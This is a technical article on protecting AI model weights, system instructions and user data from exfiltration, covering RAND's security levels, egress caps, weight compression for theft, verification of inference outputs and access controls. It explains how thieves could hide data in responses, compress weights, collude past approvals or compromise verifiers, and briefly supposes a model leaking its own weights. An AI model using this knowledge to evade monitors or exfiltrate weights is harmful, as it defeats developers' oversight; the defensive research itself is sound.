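# Securing and monitoring the connections between an AI system and its operators to prevent leaks

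## What can leak from an AI system, and through which connections

Securing an AI system's connections is a branch of information security. It covers the paths that carry data and instructions between a model and the people and organisations around it, and how to keep secrets from leaking along them. The system is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in response to a request. Its abilities come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model.

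An AI model's operators are the company that developed it, the company whose data centre houses it, the businesses that build products on it and the testers who examine it. A connection is any path that joins the model to an operator, a user or another system. Exfiltration is the movement of data out of a protected system without authorisation. Data can also leak without theft, as when an employee pastes a password into a public document.

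### What there is to lose

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The size of the weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the storage each one takes up. NVIDIA's reference page for a model by the French company Mistral, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists 675 billion parameters stored at one byte each, so the weights fill about 675 gigabytes. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is little more than half a byte per parameter, because developers can store the numbers at lower precision. At those two rates, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*) would take up between about 560 gigabytes and a terabyte. Companies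 that keep their weights secret tend to keep the size secret too, but RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the size of the most advanced models at the time in the terabytes.

Stealing a model is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

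Research methods are much smaller. Some are tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences and so lack what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls a "size defense". Credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves, are valuable because of the access they give. They are even smaller than research methods. A 256-bit cryptographic key, for example, is 32 bytes long.

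Users' data can range from a few kilobytes for one conversation to an archive larger than the model's weights for a popular service. The last item is the system instructions, text that an operator places before every conversation to set the model's role and limits. These are ordinary prose, often a page or several long. Mistral's sample code for Mistral Large 3 loads them from a plain text file.

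The table shows how long each of these would take to send over a 10 megabit per second connection, which is slower than many home internet connections. The sizes are round figures for illustration, except those of the weights and the key.

| What leaks | Rough size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 14 days |
| Weights of Mistral Large 3 | 675 gigabytes | 6 days |
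| A million conversations | 10 gigabytes | 2 hours |
| A research method, written out | 10 kilobytes | 8 thousandths of a second |
| System instructions | 10 kilobytes | 8 thousandths of a second |
| A cryptographic key | 32 bytes | 26 millionths of a second |

If copying a model's weights out of a network takes two weeks of steady traffic, a security team has time to notice and cut the connection. Egress limits, which restrict how much data may leave a network or where it may go, therefore suit weights well. They do nothing to protect a key. Operators have to keep unauthorized people from reading the key, or replace it before anyone can use a stolen copy. They can't replace a research method or a user's medical history, so they have to keep unauthorized people from reading those in the first place.

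### The route of one request

Suppose an insurance company builds an AI assistant on another company's model, and the model's developer rents its machines from a cloud provider. A clerk at the insurer types a question about a claim into the assistant.

The question starts on the clerk's laptop, which the insurer's IT department manages. Any software there with permission to read the browser can read the question before the browser encrypts it. The question then crosses the office network and the networks of one or more internet carriers. Whoever runs these networks cannot read an encrypted message, but can see its destination, size and timing.

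The insurer's server receives the question and decrypts it. It adds the system instructions, the insurer's access key and perhaps the customer's file from a database, then re-encrypts everything and sends it to the developer's programming interface (API), the entry point through which other companies' software uses the model. A contractor may stand in front of the API to absorb attacks and distribute traffic. A gateway behind the API checks the key and counts the insurer's usage, and filters screen the text for prohibited requests.

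The question then reaches an inference server in the cloud provider's data centre. The server's processors hold the model's weights in memory while they work on the clerk's text, so the developer's most valuable secret is on the same machine as an outsider's input. Customers expect that machine to answer at any hour, and RAND identified this need for constant online availability as a serious constraint on how far a developer can isolate a model. The response goes back through the filters, the gateway, the insurer's server and the carriers to the clerk's screen, and the developer and the insurer may each store a copy along the way.

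At least four organisations have now handled the exchange (the insurer, an internet carrier, the developer and the cloud provider), or five with the contractor. The clerk has knowingly dealt with only one of them. Other arrangements involve fewer organisations. Mistral's sample code, for example, sends requests to an address on the user's own computer, which is possible because Mistral publishes the weights. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret cannot distribute them so freely.

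### Connections that users never see

Many of the paths to a model carry no user requests. The most obvious are staff accounts. Researchers who modify models and engineers who keep the servers running both need more access than a customer has. The specialists RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said no company could secure its weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Staff accounts also connect the model to whatever computers staff use for work. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, one of RAND's examples, the first boundary to fail was an employee's personal computer, where a security update for a media program had been available for more than two years but not installed.

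The hosting company has custody of the machines, and its technicians have physical access to them. Suppliers reach the system through the third-party code a developer builds into its software, the equipment it installs, and the information it shares with vendors so that they can do their jobs. RAND's recommendations for stopping organised criminals cover the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

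Tools add connections that the model operates. An agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks, may have a browser, a terminal or a mailbox, each of which can carry data both in and out. Prompt injection, text in a web page or email that the system wrongly treats as an instruction, enters through these connections. Outside testers often need more access than customers get, such as a version of the model without its usual filters, or a look at internal records. Operators keep logs to find out what went wrong, but a full log of a system's conversations is also a second copy of its users' data, often readable by a different set of people.

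### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of letting a program use confidential data without leaking it is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, called a service. The service needs the data to do its work, but the customer needs to be sure that it won't send the data to the service's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Ordinary access control doesn't help, because the customer has already given the service access. The customer also may not find out about a leak, because it generally leaves no evidence, unlike a bad computation, which produces wrong results.

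Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is anything that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. The outsider doesn't even need the file's contents, because whether the file is open or closed can stand for a one or a zero. A legitimate channel is an output that the service is supposed to produce. His example was the bill, which the service's owner has to see and whose exact amount could encode part of the customer's data. He thought restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A covert channel is one that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a service could vary how hard it works the computer, and a second program on the same machine could read the message from changes in its own speed. Noise slows such a channel but does not close it, because suitable coding can get the message through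 as long as the sender has any effect on what the receiver observes.

All three kinds of channel have counterparts in an AI system. The legitimate channel is the response. Storage channels include logs, the files that an agent writes, and the notes that some assistants keep between conversations. The size and timing of encrypted messages can serve as covert channels if someone uses them on purpose, and engineers call them side channels when they give information away by accident.

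Lampson's customer was guarding data against the owner of the program. An AI developer is also guarding its own secrets and other users' data against the person who asks the question, so the response can leak information as the bill could in Lampson's example.

Lampson considered two ways to seal a program. The first, total isolation, forbids the program to call any other program, and he dismissed it as "quite impractical". The second, masking, lets the party with the secret determine everything the program sends into its legitimate and covert channels. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the amount from a published price list and the program's owner can accept or refuse it. It cannot work for a language model's responses, because a developer who could fix every response in advance would have no use for the model. A system that answers questions therefore always has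 at least one channel open for text that nobody at the company has chosen.

The channel can also carry a lot of data. A 500-word response is about 3 kilobytes, enough to hold the 32-byte key from the table nearly a hundred times. A service that sends ten million such responses a day sends 30 gigabytes, so its entire output would take 52 days to equal the size of Kimi K3's weights.

Where masking would take too many resources, Lampson proposed putting an upper bound on how much information the covert channels can carry. Two years later, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. His conclusion about legitimate channels is more plausible for a bill than for pages of free text. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in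 *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that operators can reduce leakage but cannot eliminate it while keeping the system useful, and that even a very small leak can do great harm.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

If no useful system is perfectly tight, a developer has to decide whom it means to keep out. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave the industry terms for discussing that decision. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, national security and the security industry, and on a search for real cases of each method of theft. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to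 AI, interception of data and signals, physical entry, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Money spent against one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

RAND also defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each with a security level (SL) meant to stop it. The levels are cumulative.

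| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | One measure that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Staff reach the weights only through software that hampers copying |
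| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits in hardware on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it wrote only that someone could plausibly make that claim, and added that nobody could yet achieve that level in 2024. The scale rests on expert judgement, not on trials. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the two highest levels ranged from the belief that SL3 would already stop everyone to the belief that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that reports meeting SL3 has therefore told outsiders which measures it took, without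 showing that they would stop a criminal syndicate.

Researchers have nonetheless kept using the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused its attacker classes for research methods in 2026. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top level and warns that AI models will make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If that is right, the 2024 budgets in the table overstate what an attack of a given quality now costs.

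*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. Draft 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Its authors wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre firms.

### Basic principles of defence

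Four ideas from general computer security recur at every connection. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that the job requires. An engineer trying to make responses faster needs to send the model requests and time the results, but does not need to copy the weight files. RAND observed that most work with weights is like this, so a restrictive interface can replace direct access for most staff.

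Defence in depth means placing several independent barriers in front of the same asset, so that one failure does not expose it. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred only if their failures are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off both, an attacker who takes over that account can get past both.

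An allow-list blocks everything that isn't on it. The usual alternative, a list of forbidden items, lets through anything its writers did not anticipate. The SL5 draft allows machines with direct access to the weights to run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature, so even a harmless program is blocked if it doesn't meet both conditions.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, and is the closest practical approximation to Lampson's total isolation. Thiergart and colleagues prescribe one for the network on which a company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. This is feasible for the company they have in mind, which earns more from the research its models do in-house than from serving customers. A public chatbot could not run on such a network. Some data still crosses the air gap,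 because the company must bring in training data from outside, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack vectors.

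## Limiting how much data can leave the network

The developer of a public chatbot cannot air-gap it, but can still cap how much data leaves the network. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, contrasts model weights with the files that security teams usually guard, such as source code or a dissident's emails. An intruder can copy those files in moments, but a terabyte of weights takes longer, and the defender can decide how much longer by setting the cap.

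A daily cap on outbound data limits theft however the intruder got in. If the cap is 100 gigabytes, an intruder can send out at most 100 gigabytes of model weights a day, whether they used a stolen password or a previously unknown software flaw.

Redwood Research also estimated how much text a model writes over its lifetime. As a rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the estimate assumes that customers have the model write about as many tokens as it read in training. At roughly four bytes per token of English, that is 80 bytes of text per parameter. Each parameter takes up one or two bytes, so lifetime output would be 40 to 80 times the size of the weights. Redwood Research allowed that the true figure could be ten or a hundred times higher, but hoped that heavy compression of the text might bring the total below the size of the weights. Even a thief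 who controlled every server could then never finish sending out the weights. The author put the odds at 25 percent that such a scheme could cheaply rule out theft by anyone who did not physically enter the data centre, and at 60 percent that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs follows from four quantities:

time to steal = (size of weights × compressed fraction) ÷ (permitted outbound rate × usable share)

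The size of the weights is the storage they take up on the developer's servers. The compressed fraction is the fraction of that size that remains after the thief compresses the file, so it is 1 without compression and 1/16 for a file made sixteen times smaller. The permitted outbound rate is the cap on outgoing data, in bytes per day. The usable share is the fraction of outgoing traffic the thief can fill with stolen data without setting off an alarm.

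*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 1 terabyte of weights that sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day. Stealing the weights would take one day if the thief could use all of that traffic, but 200 days if the thief could use only 0.5 percent of it.

The one-day figure is a worst case. The thief would have to replace every response to every customer for 24 hours, and customers would complain long before the end. A thief who corrupted a tenth of the traffic would need ten days. But the cap has to be high enough for busy hours, which leaves spare capacity that a thief can use at other times. Operators can reduce this spare capacity by allowing short bursts while fixing the total for the day. They also have to apply the cap to all their servers together. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder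 who takes over 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which could be over before anyone reacts.

A delay of years gives a security team time to react, and it may also make the theft pointless, because the stolen model will be obsolete by the time the last piece arrives.

### Weights that shrink

A thief can compress a model's weights before stealing them. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, typically to a half or a quarter of their original size, but the compressed model still has to answer quickly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief doesn't have this constraint. The thief can take a badly degraded copy and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

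Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and cut its storage from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then retrained the compressed copy on a billion tokens, about a seven-thousandth of what Alibaba had used. The retrained copy scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Elsewhere they assume 32-fold compression and suggest that 100-fold may be possible. For the terabyte model above, these ratios give the following times.

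| Weights shrunk by | All traffic usable | 0.5% of traffic usable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 day | 200 days |
| 16 times | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| 32 times | 45 minutes | 6 days |
| 100 times | 14 minutes | 2 days |

The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. At 0.58 bits per parameter, a 28-fold reduction, the small model's score fell to 48.4 percent. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, degraded more. Its score fell from 70.5 percent to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per parameter, and it lost five points even at 3 bits. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining, so a thief who retrained it for longer might recover some of the loss. For ratios of 100 and above, they relied on Meta's Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals at a 160-fold reduction, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. They also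 found that larger models tended to compress with less error, which increases the risk for the companies with the most to lose.

These ratios also assume that models start at 16 bits per parameter, but many developers already store theirs in less. Kimi K3 uses about 4.5 bits, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would reduce it from 1.56 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes, a factor of four. Mistral Large 3, at 8 bits, would shrink by a factor of seven. A developer setting a cap should therefore start from the number of parameters, because file size is a poor guide to how small a thief could make the model.

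Brown and colleagues also estimated a thief's chance of stealing the weights before anyone noticed. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, and 100 million daily users, with the thief controlling 200,000 of the accounts. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and the thief can use a tenth of the data. At the resulting 600 megabytes a day, stealing the full weights would take 6,000 days, and stealing weights shrunk to 1/32 of their size would take 188 days.

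If the chance of detection on any day is p and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent, which gives the thief about a 0.25 percent chance of stealing the full weights and an 83 percent chance of stealing the compressed ones. Raising p to 1 percent lowers the chance for the compressed weights to 15 percent, so the result depends at least as much on the quality of the monitoring as on the compression. Brown and colleagues also assume that p stays the same however much data the thief moves, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

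Brown and colleagues tested three ways to make the weights a worse target for theft. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Rearranging the weights at intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces copied on different days. They found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, although rebuilding the whole model was much harder. They had most success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second for one layer, and it survived further training. It cannot stop a theft, but it can help a company trace one unless the thief knows how to remove it. They did not test deliberate removal.

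### Caps in practice

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its model weights. These controls limit the rate of outbound traffic, and security systems can block a transfer when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's systems. To set the limits, engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, and Anthropic said this had also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

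In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable protections for its weights, ahead of the rule that a second employee must approve access. It said only that the controls make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The company designed the whole programme to stop most non-state attackers, and said that state attackers and sophisticated insiders were out of scope. Neither the announcement nor the list in the risk report gives the cap as a number, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft from Anthropic would take.

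The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further, adding weight enclaves inside the air-gapped network described earlier. An enclave contains the most sensitive weights and the machines that have to read them for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings. Staff, less sensitive models and the experiments that AI systems run are in the rest of the network. They send requests into the enclave and get responses back across its boundary.

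At that boundary, hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls all the software inside. A software limit would be only as trustworthy as the computer enforcing it. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to hold "even if attempts go undetected", with traffic analysis and other monitoring as additional layers. If the boundary lets out 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who could use all of that traffic would need 1,000 days to take a terabyte of weights. Shrinking the weights by a factor of 16 would cut that to about 62 days, and shrinking them by a factor of 100 would cut it to ten. The draft doesn't set a threshold, which would depend on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects.

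To work within a limit this tight, Thiergart and colleagues suggest running tasks that need a lot of data inside the enclave and discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its response leaves. The most capable model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. Data too large to send within the limit has to be moved on encrypted physical media. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network link may join one enclave directly to another. The wider network can span several sites, but data passing between them goes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

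All of this assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company needs other controls otherwise. A company that uses its best model mainly for internal research can probably meet that condition. One that serves millions of customers sends out far more text, so it also has to reduce the share of that text a thief can use.

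### Checking responses against a trusted re-run

Rinberg and colleagues worked on that share. Their method relies on inference being almost repeatable. At each step a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, request and seed, an uncompromised server should pick the same tokens again. Tiny rounding differences between runs occasionally change the result, but in the experiments more than one token was plausible at only about 2 percent of positions once the seed was fixed. A thief who has taken over the server and wants to hide data in its responses has to change some of those tokens, and running the request again can expose the change.

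In the proposed system, the gateway between the server and the outside world logs every request and response, along with the seed and the software version. A separate verification server picks some of these at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. This takes less compute than generating the responses did, because the verification server already has the finished text and can calculate the probabilities for every position in one pass. That is typically three to ten times faster than generating the text token by token. The verification server then scores each token by how likely an uncompromised server would have been to choose it, and the security team reviews large discrepancies.

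The sample can be small. If 1 percent of all messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does. To have the same chance of including at least 100, the sample must have 12,460 messages.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much data could still get past the verifier by counting the tokens it would accept at each position. If it would accept only one, the thief can send nothing at that position, and if it would accept two, the thief can send one bit by choosing between them. The limit for a whole response is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens, summed over all positions. This bound holds for any hiding technique, including unknown ones, as long as the thief avoids being flagged.

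The tests covered four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The prompts were 500 real user requests, with responses of up to 500 tokens. The 200-day figure comes from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the verifier left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the capacity they would have if they could choose tokens freely.

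The paper is inconsistent about how often the verifier raises a false alarm. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or one in a hundred, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in ten thousand. The system scores text token by token. If the false-alarm rate is also per token, an honest 500-token response would trigger about five false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one response in twenty would trigger any at the lower rate. A security team could perhaps handle the lower rate by looking for patterns across many responses, but the higher rate would produce too many false alarms to manage.

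The 0.5 percent comes from ordinary prompts and fairly small models. Rinberg and colleagues note that a determined thief might find prompts that give the model more freedom, but they do not determine how large that effect would be. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Some versions accept a wider range of tokens, which would give a thief more room to hide data.

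The guarantee also depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system. The verification server must run its code as written and must not leak the weights itself. The log must contain every outgoing message exactly as it was sent, and the thief must be unable to predict or influence which messages the verifier will check. The random numbers must come from a source the thief can't control, because otherwise a server could hide a message in its choice of seeds while every token looked normal. The scheme also assumes there are no side channels, such as the timing of messages.

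Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they sound. The verifier doesn't have to keep up with customer requests, so it can be slow, simple and almost completely isolated, and it needs to send out little more than a verdict. A different team could run it on different equipment. But an intruder who can take over the inference servers will probably attack the verifier too, and the scheme adds little protection if both are compromised. The scheme would also miss a model that leaked its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would produce the same output.

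### Making honest traffic smaller

Developers can also lower the cap by compressing legitimate responses. Redwood Research proposed placing a copy of a weaker model, one whose theft the developer could accept, on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token of the strong model's response. Where the predictions are good, very little data has to cross, and the outer copy reconstructs the full text for the customer. In its optimistic case, Redwood Research hoped this would cut the data crossing the boundary by a factor of 100.

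*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratio of compressed to original size that such methods achieve. An off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.18 on real chatbot conversations. Versions of it trained on particular topics, such as code or creative writing, reached 0.09 when the topic matched. Choosing the version automatically from the user's prompt gave 0.10. At that ratio, the developer can set the cap about ten times lower, and the customer still gets exactly the same words. In the terabyte example, the worst case goes from one day to ten.

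Rewriting text before compressing it can shrink it further. Rinberg and colleagues had a model write a full solution to a competition mathematics problem and then rewrite it as briefly as possible. Compressing the rewrite gave ratios of 0.034 to 0.039, which would lengthen the worst case to nearly a month. Picking the most compressible of several candidates lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. They did not measure whether readers found the shorter texts as clear, and someone who asks for an explanation may want the steps that the rewrite removes.

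In the most extreme method, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answers them, and the small model revises its work. Only the ten answers need to cross the boundary. They take up ten bits, which is 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full response from the stronger model. If every request could work this way, a terabyte of daily traffic would shrink to between 0.6 and 4 gigabytes.

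But the ten bits only give the small model a chance to correct its own response, rather than delivering the stronger model's. Rinberg and colleagues counted how often the small model succeeded on problems that it had previously failed and the stronger model had solved. As a control, they had the small model answer its own questions, so that nothing crossed the boundary.

| Test | Problems | Solved after asking itself | Solved after asking the stronger model |
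|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% |

On most of these tests the control did nearly as well, and on two it did slightly better. Only geometry shows a gain of more than six points. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the small model check its work rather than from the ten bits. In 31 percent of the successful corrections, the stronger model had answered "yes" to every question. The stronger model also had the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have with a real customer. The experiment therefore gives little reason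 to think that ten bits can replace a strong model's response. The evidence for the tenfold lossless saving is much stronger.

With both verification and lossless compression, the theft still takes 200 days, not 2,000, because the tenfold saving from compression does not multiply the 200-fold slowdown from verification. Verification limits how many bits a thief can hide in each token of the response. In the terabyte example, that limit is 0.5 percent of the traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day. Compression reduces the total traffic to 100 gigabytes a day but preserves every token, including whichever ones the thief chose. The thief can therefore still get the same 5 gigabytes out each day, which is now 5 percent of the traffic.

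### Where caps run into trouble

Training a model across several sites conflicts with a tight cap. Usually, each site repeatedly calculates a correction for every parameter and exchanges these corrections with the other sites. One uncompressed exchange is about as large as the weights, so a cap that made stealing the weights take months would make each such exchange take months too. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that their rules might make such training infeasible. They speculatively suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. The disks would bypass the cap, so their safety would depend on the encryption and the courier. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for evidence on whether long-distance links, even with several encryption devices in series, could withstand a state attacker.

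Video weakens the basic premise that the weights are much larger than the output. Brown and colleagues estimated how much data an average user would receive from services that offer progressively richer media. The times below use their example of a 3.6-terabyte model and a thief with 200,000 accounts.

| What each user receives in a day | Data per user | Time to steal full weights | Time if shrunk 32 times |
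|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, audio and video. Only text then crosses the language model's network boundary, and the heavy traffic comes from the media servers. This works when a less valuable model generates the media, but not when a company's most valuable model makes the video itself.

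Another objection is that these refinements make a cap less simple, and simplicity is its main attraction. A counter that stops traffic at a fixed total needs very little code, and a slow cable limits traffic without any code. Compression adds a second model, with a copy on each side of the boundary. The copies have to make identical predictions, because a small rounding difference can garble the rest of a response. Customers also expect to see text as the model writes it, so it has to be sent in many tiny messages, and the addressing information on each can take up more data than its contents. Redwood Research thought a developer might have to write its own network protocol to avoid this.

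The objection is stronger against verification than against compression. If the decompression software outside the boundary breaks or an intruder takes it over, customers may get nonsense, but no extra data gets past the cap. A compromised verifier, however, can approve anything. A developer can therefore experiment with compression at some risk to its service, but must get verification right before relying on it.

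An intruder also may not need to take the weights out. Redwood Research notes in its proposal that someone who broke into the data centre could run the model there, without the usual monitoring, until someone noticed. This is less serious than losing the model permanently, but it could still do great damage. A rival could also collect the model's responses through ordinary access and train its own model on them.

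Even a cap far too tight for a public service would not protect small secrets. Under a cap of one megabyte a day, a terabyte of model weights would take about 2,700 years to leave the network, but a 10-kilobyte description of a research method would take 14 minutes and a 32-byte cryptographic key would take less than three seconds.

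## Controlling which people and programs can reach the model

An egress limit cannot protect small secrets, so an operator also has to control who can read them. The same controls protect the weights, because an intruder must reach the weights before sending them out.

### One engineer's request

Suppose an engineer needs to read a model's weights directly to find out why the model has started giving corrupted answers. Her company combines the controls described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) with stricter ones from the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

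She starts on a company-managed laptop because the login system rejects any other machine. The laptop runs only approved programs and must have the latest security updates. These requirements keep attackers from getting in through a neglected home computer, the first boundary to fail at LastPass. They don't stop an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw in an approved program.

An engineer logs in with her password and a hardware key, a small device that answers a fresh mathematical challenge from the login page. The answer works only on the genuine site, so an attacker can't log in with a stolen password alone or with what a fake login page collects. After the login, the server gives her browser a session token, a string of characters that replaces the password and the key until it expires. Anyone who steals the token can act as the engineer without touching the key. Companies limit the damage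 by keeping sessions short, tying each one to a single device and requiring another touch of the key before a sensitive action. Malicious software on her laptop could still wait for her to log in and then use her session.

After logging in, an engineer must still request access to the weights, giving a reason and asking for four hours. Suppose 50 engineers each need four hours a month. If they all had permanent access, an attacker could read the weights through any of their accounts at any time. With four-hour permissions, each account has access for about 0.5 percent of the month, so the attacker has to wait for a real request to hijack or file a false one that a colleague will see.

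Two-party authorisation requires a colleague to approve a request at the time it is made. This stops a thief acting alone or an outsider who has taken over one account. It fails if the approver approves the request without reading it or believes a plausible lie, or if the attacker controls two accounts.

Two-person approval also fails against two insiders who work together. The SL5 draft includes advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating approvers for this reason. If an engineer can choose her approver, a dishonest pair succeeds every time. If the system picks one of 19 eligible colleagues at random, the accomplice gets the request only about 5 percent of the time. Otherwise an honest colleague sees it, which helps only if something about the request looks wrong. Thiergart and colleagues also want at least one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted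 group of staff. They suggest splitting cryptographic keys so that neither person's part works alone. An administrator then can't override the rule in software, but two colluders can still combine their parts.

Even with approval, the engineer can't type commands on a machine that holds the weights, because the SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves. She must instead submit a diagnostic program that has passed testing and carries a valid signature, which prevents her from improvising a way to copy the weights. But the signature requirement doesn't stop two colluders if one writes the program and the other reviews it. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker could combine several individually authorised operations to extract data, and that current AI hardware has no mechanism to prevent this.

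The system records the session so investigators can reconstruct what she did. Her permission expires after four hours, so a token stolen the next day won't open the weights. Expiry can't bring back a file that has already left, so the company relies mainly on its egress limit, and on someone reviewing the recording in time, to protect against two people who collude.

### The same checks for software

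Programs read the weights far more often than people do. An inference server uses them all day, so no one could approve each read. Instead, the developer has to approve the server's software in advance and use an allow-list to block all other programs.

Program allow-listing, code signing and change control subject software to checks like those on the engineer. A signature identifies the key used to approve a program, much as the hardware key identifies the engineer, and it also reveals any later change to the program. Change control requires a second person to review new code before it is used.

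Anthropic uses allow-listing on staff devices, but claims only that this and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware". For code repositories that contain weights or security systems, it requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on every change. Named teams are responsible for the most critical parts.

These controls don't restrict what an approved program does once it is running. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "living-off-the-land" attacks, in which an intruder misuses software already on the machine and may not need to add any code. A signed program can still be unsafe, and anyone who steals the signing key can approve any program.

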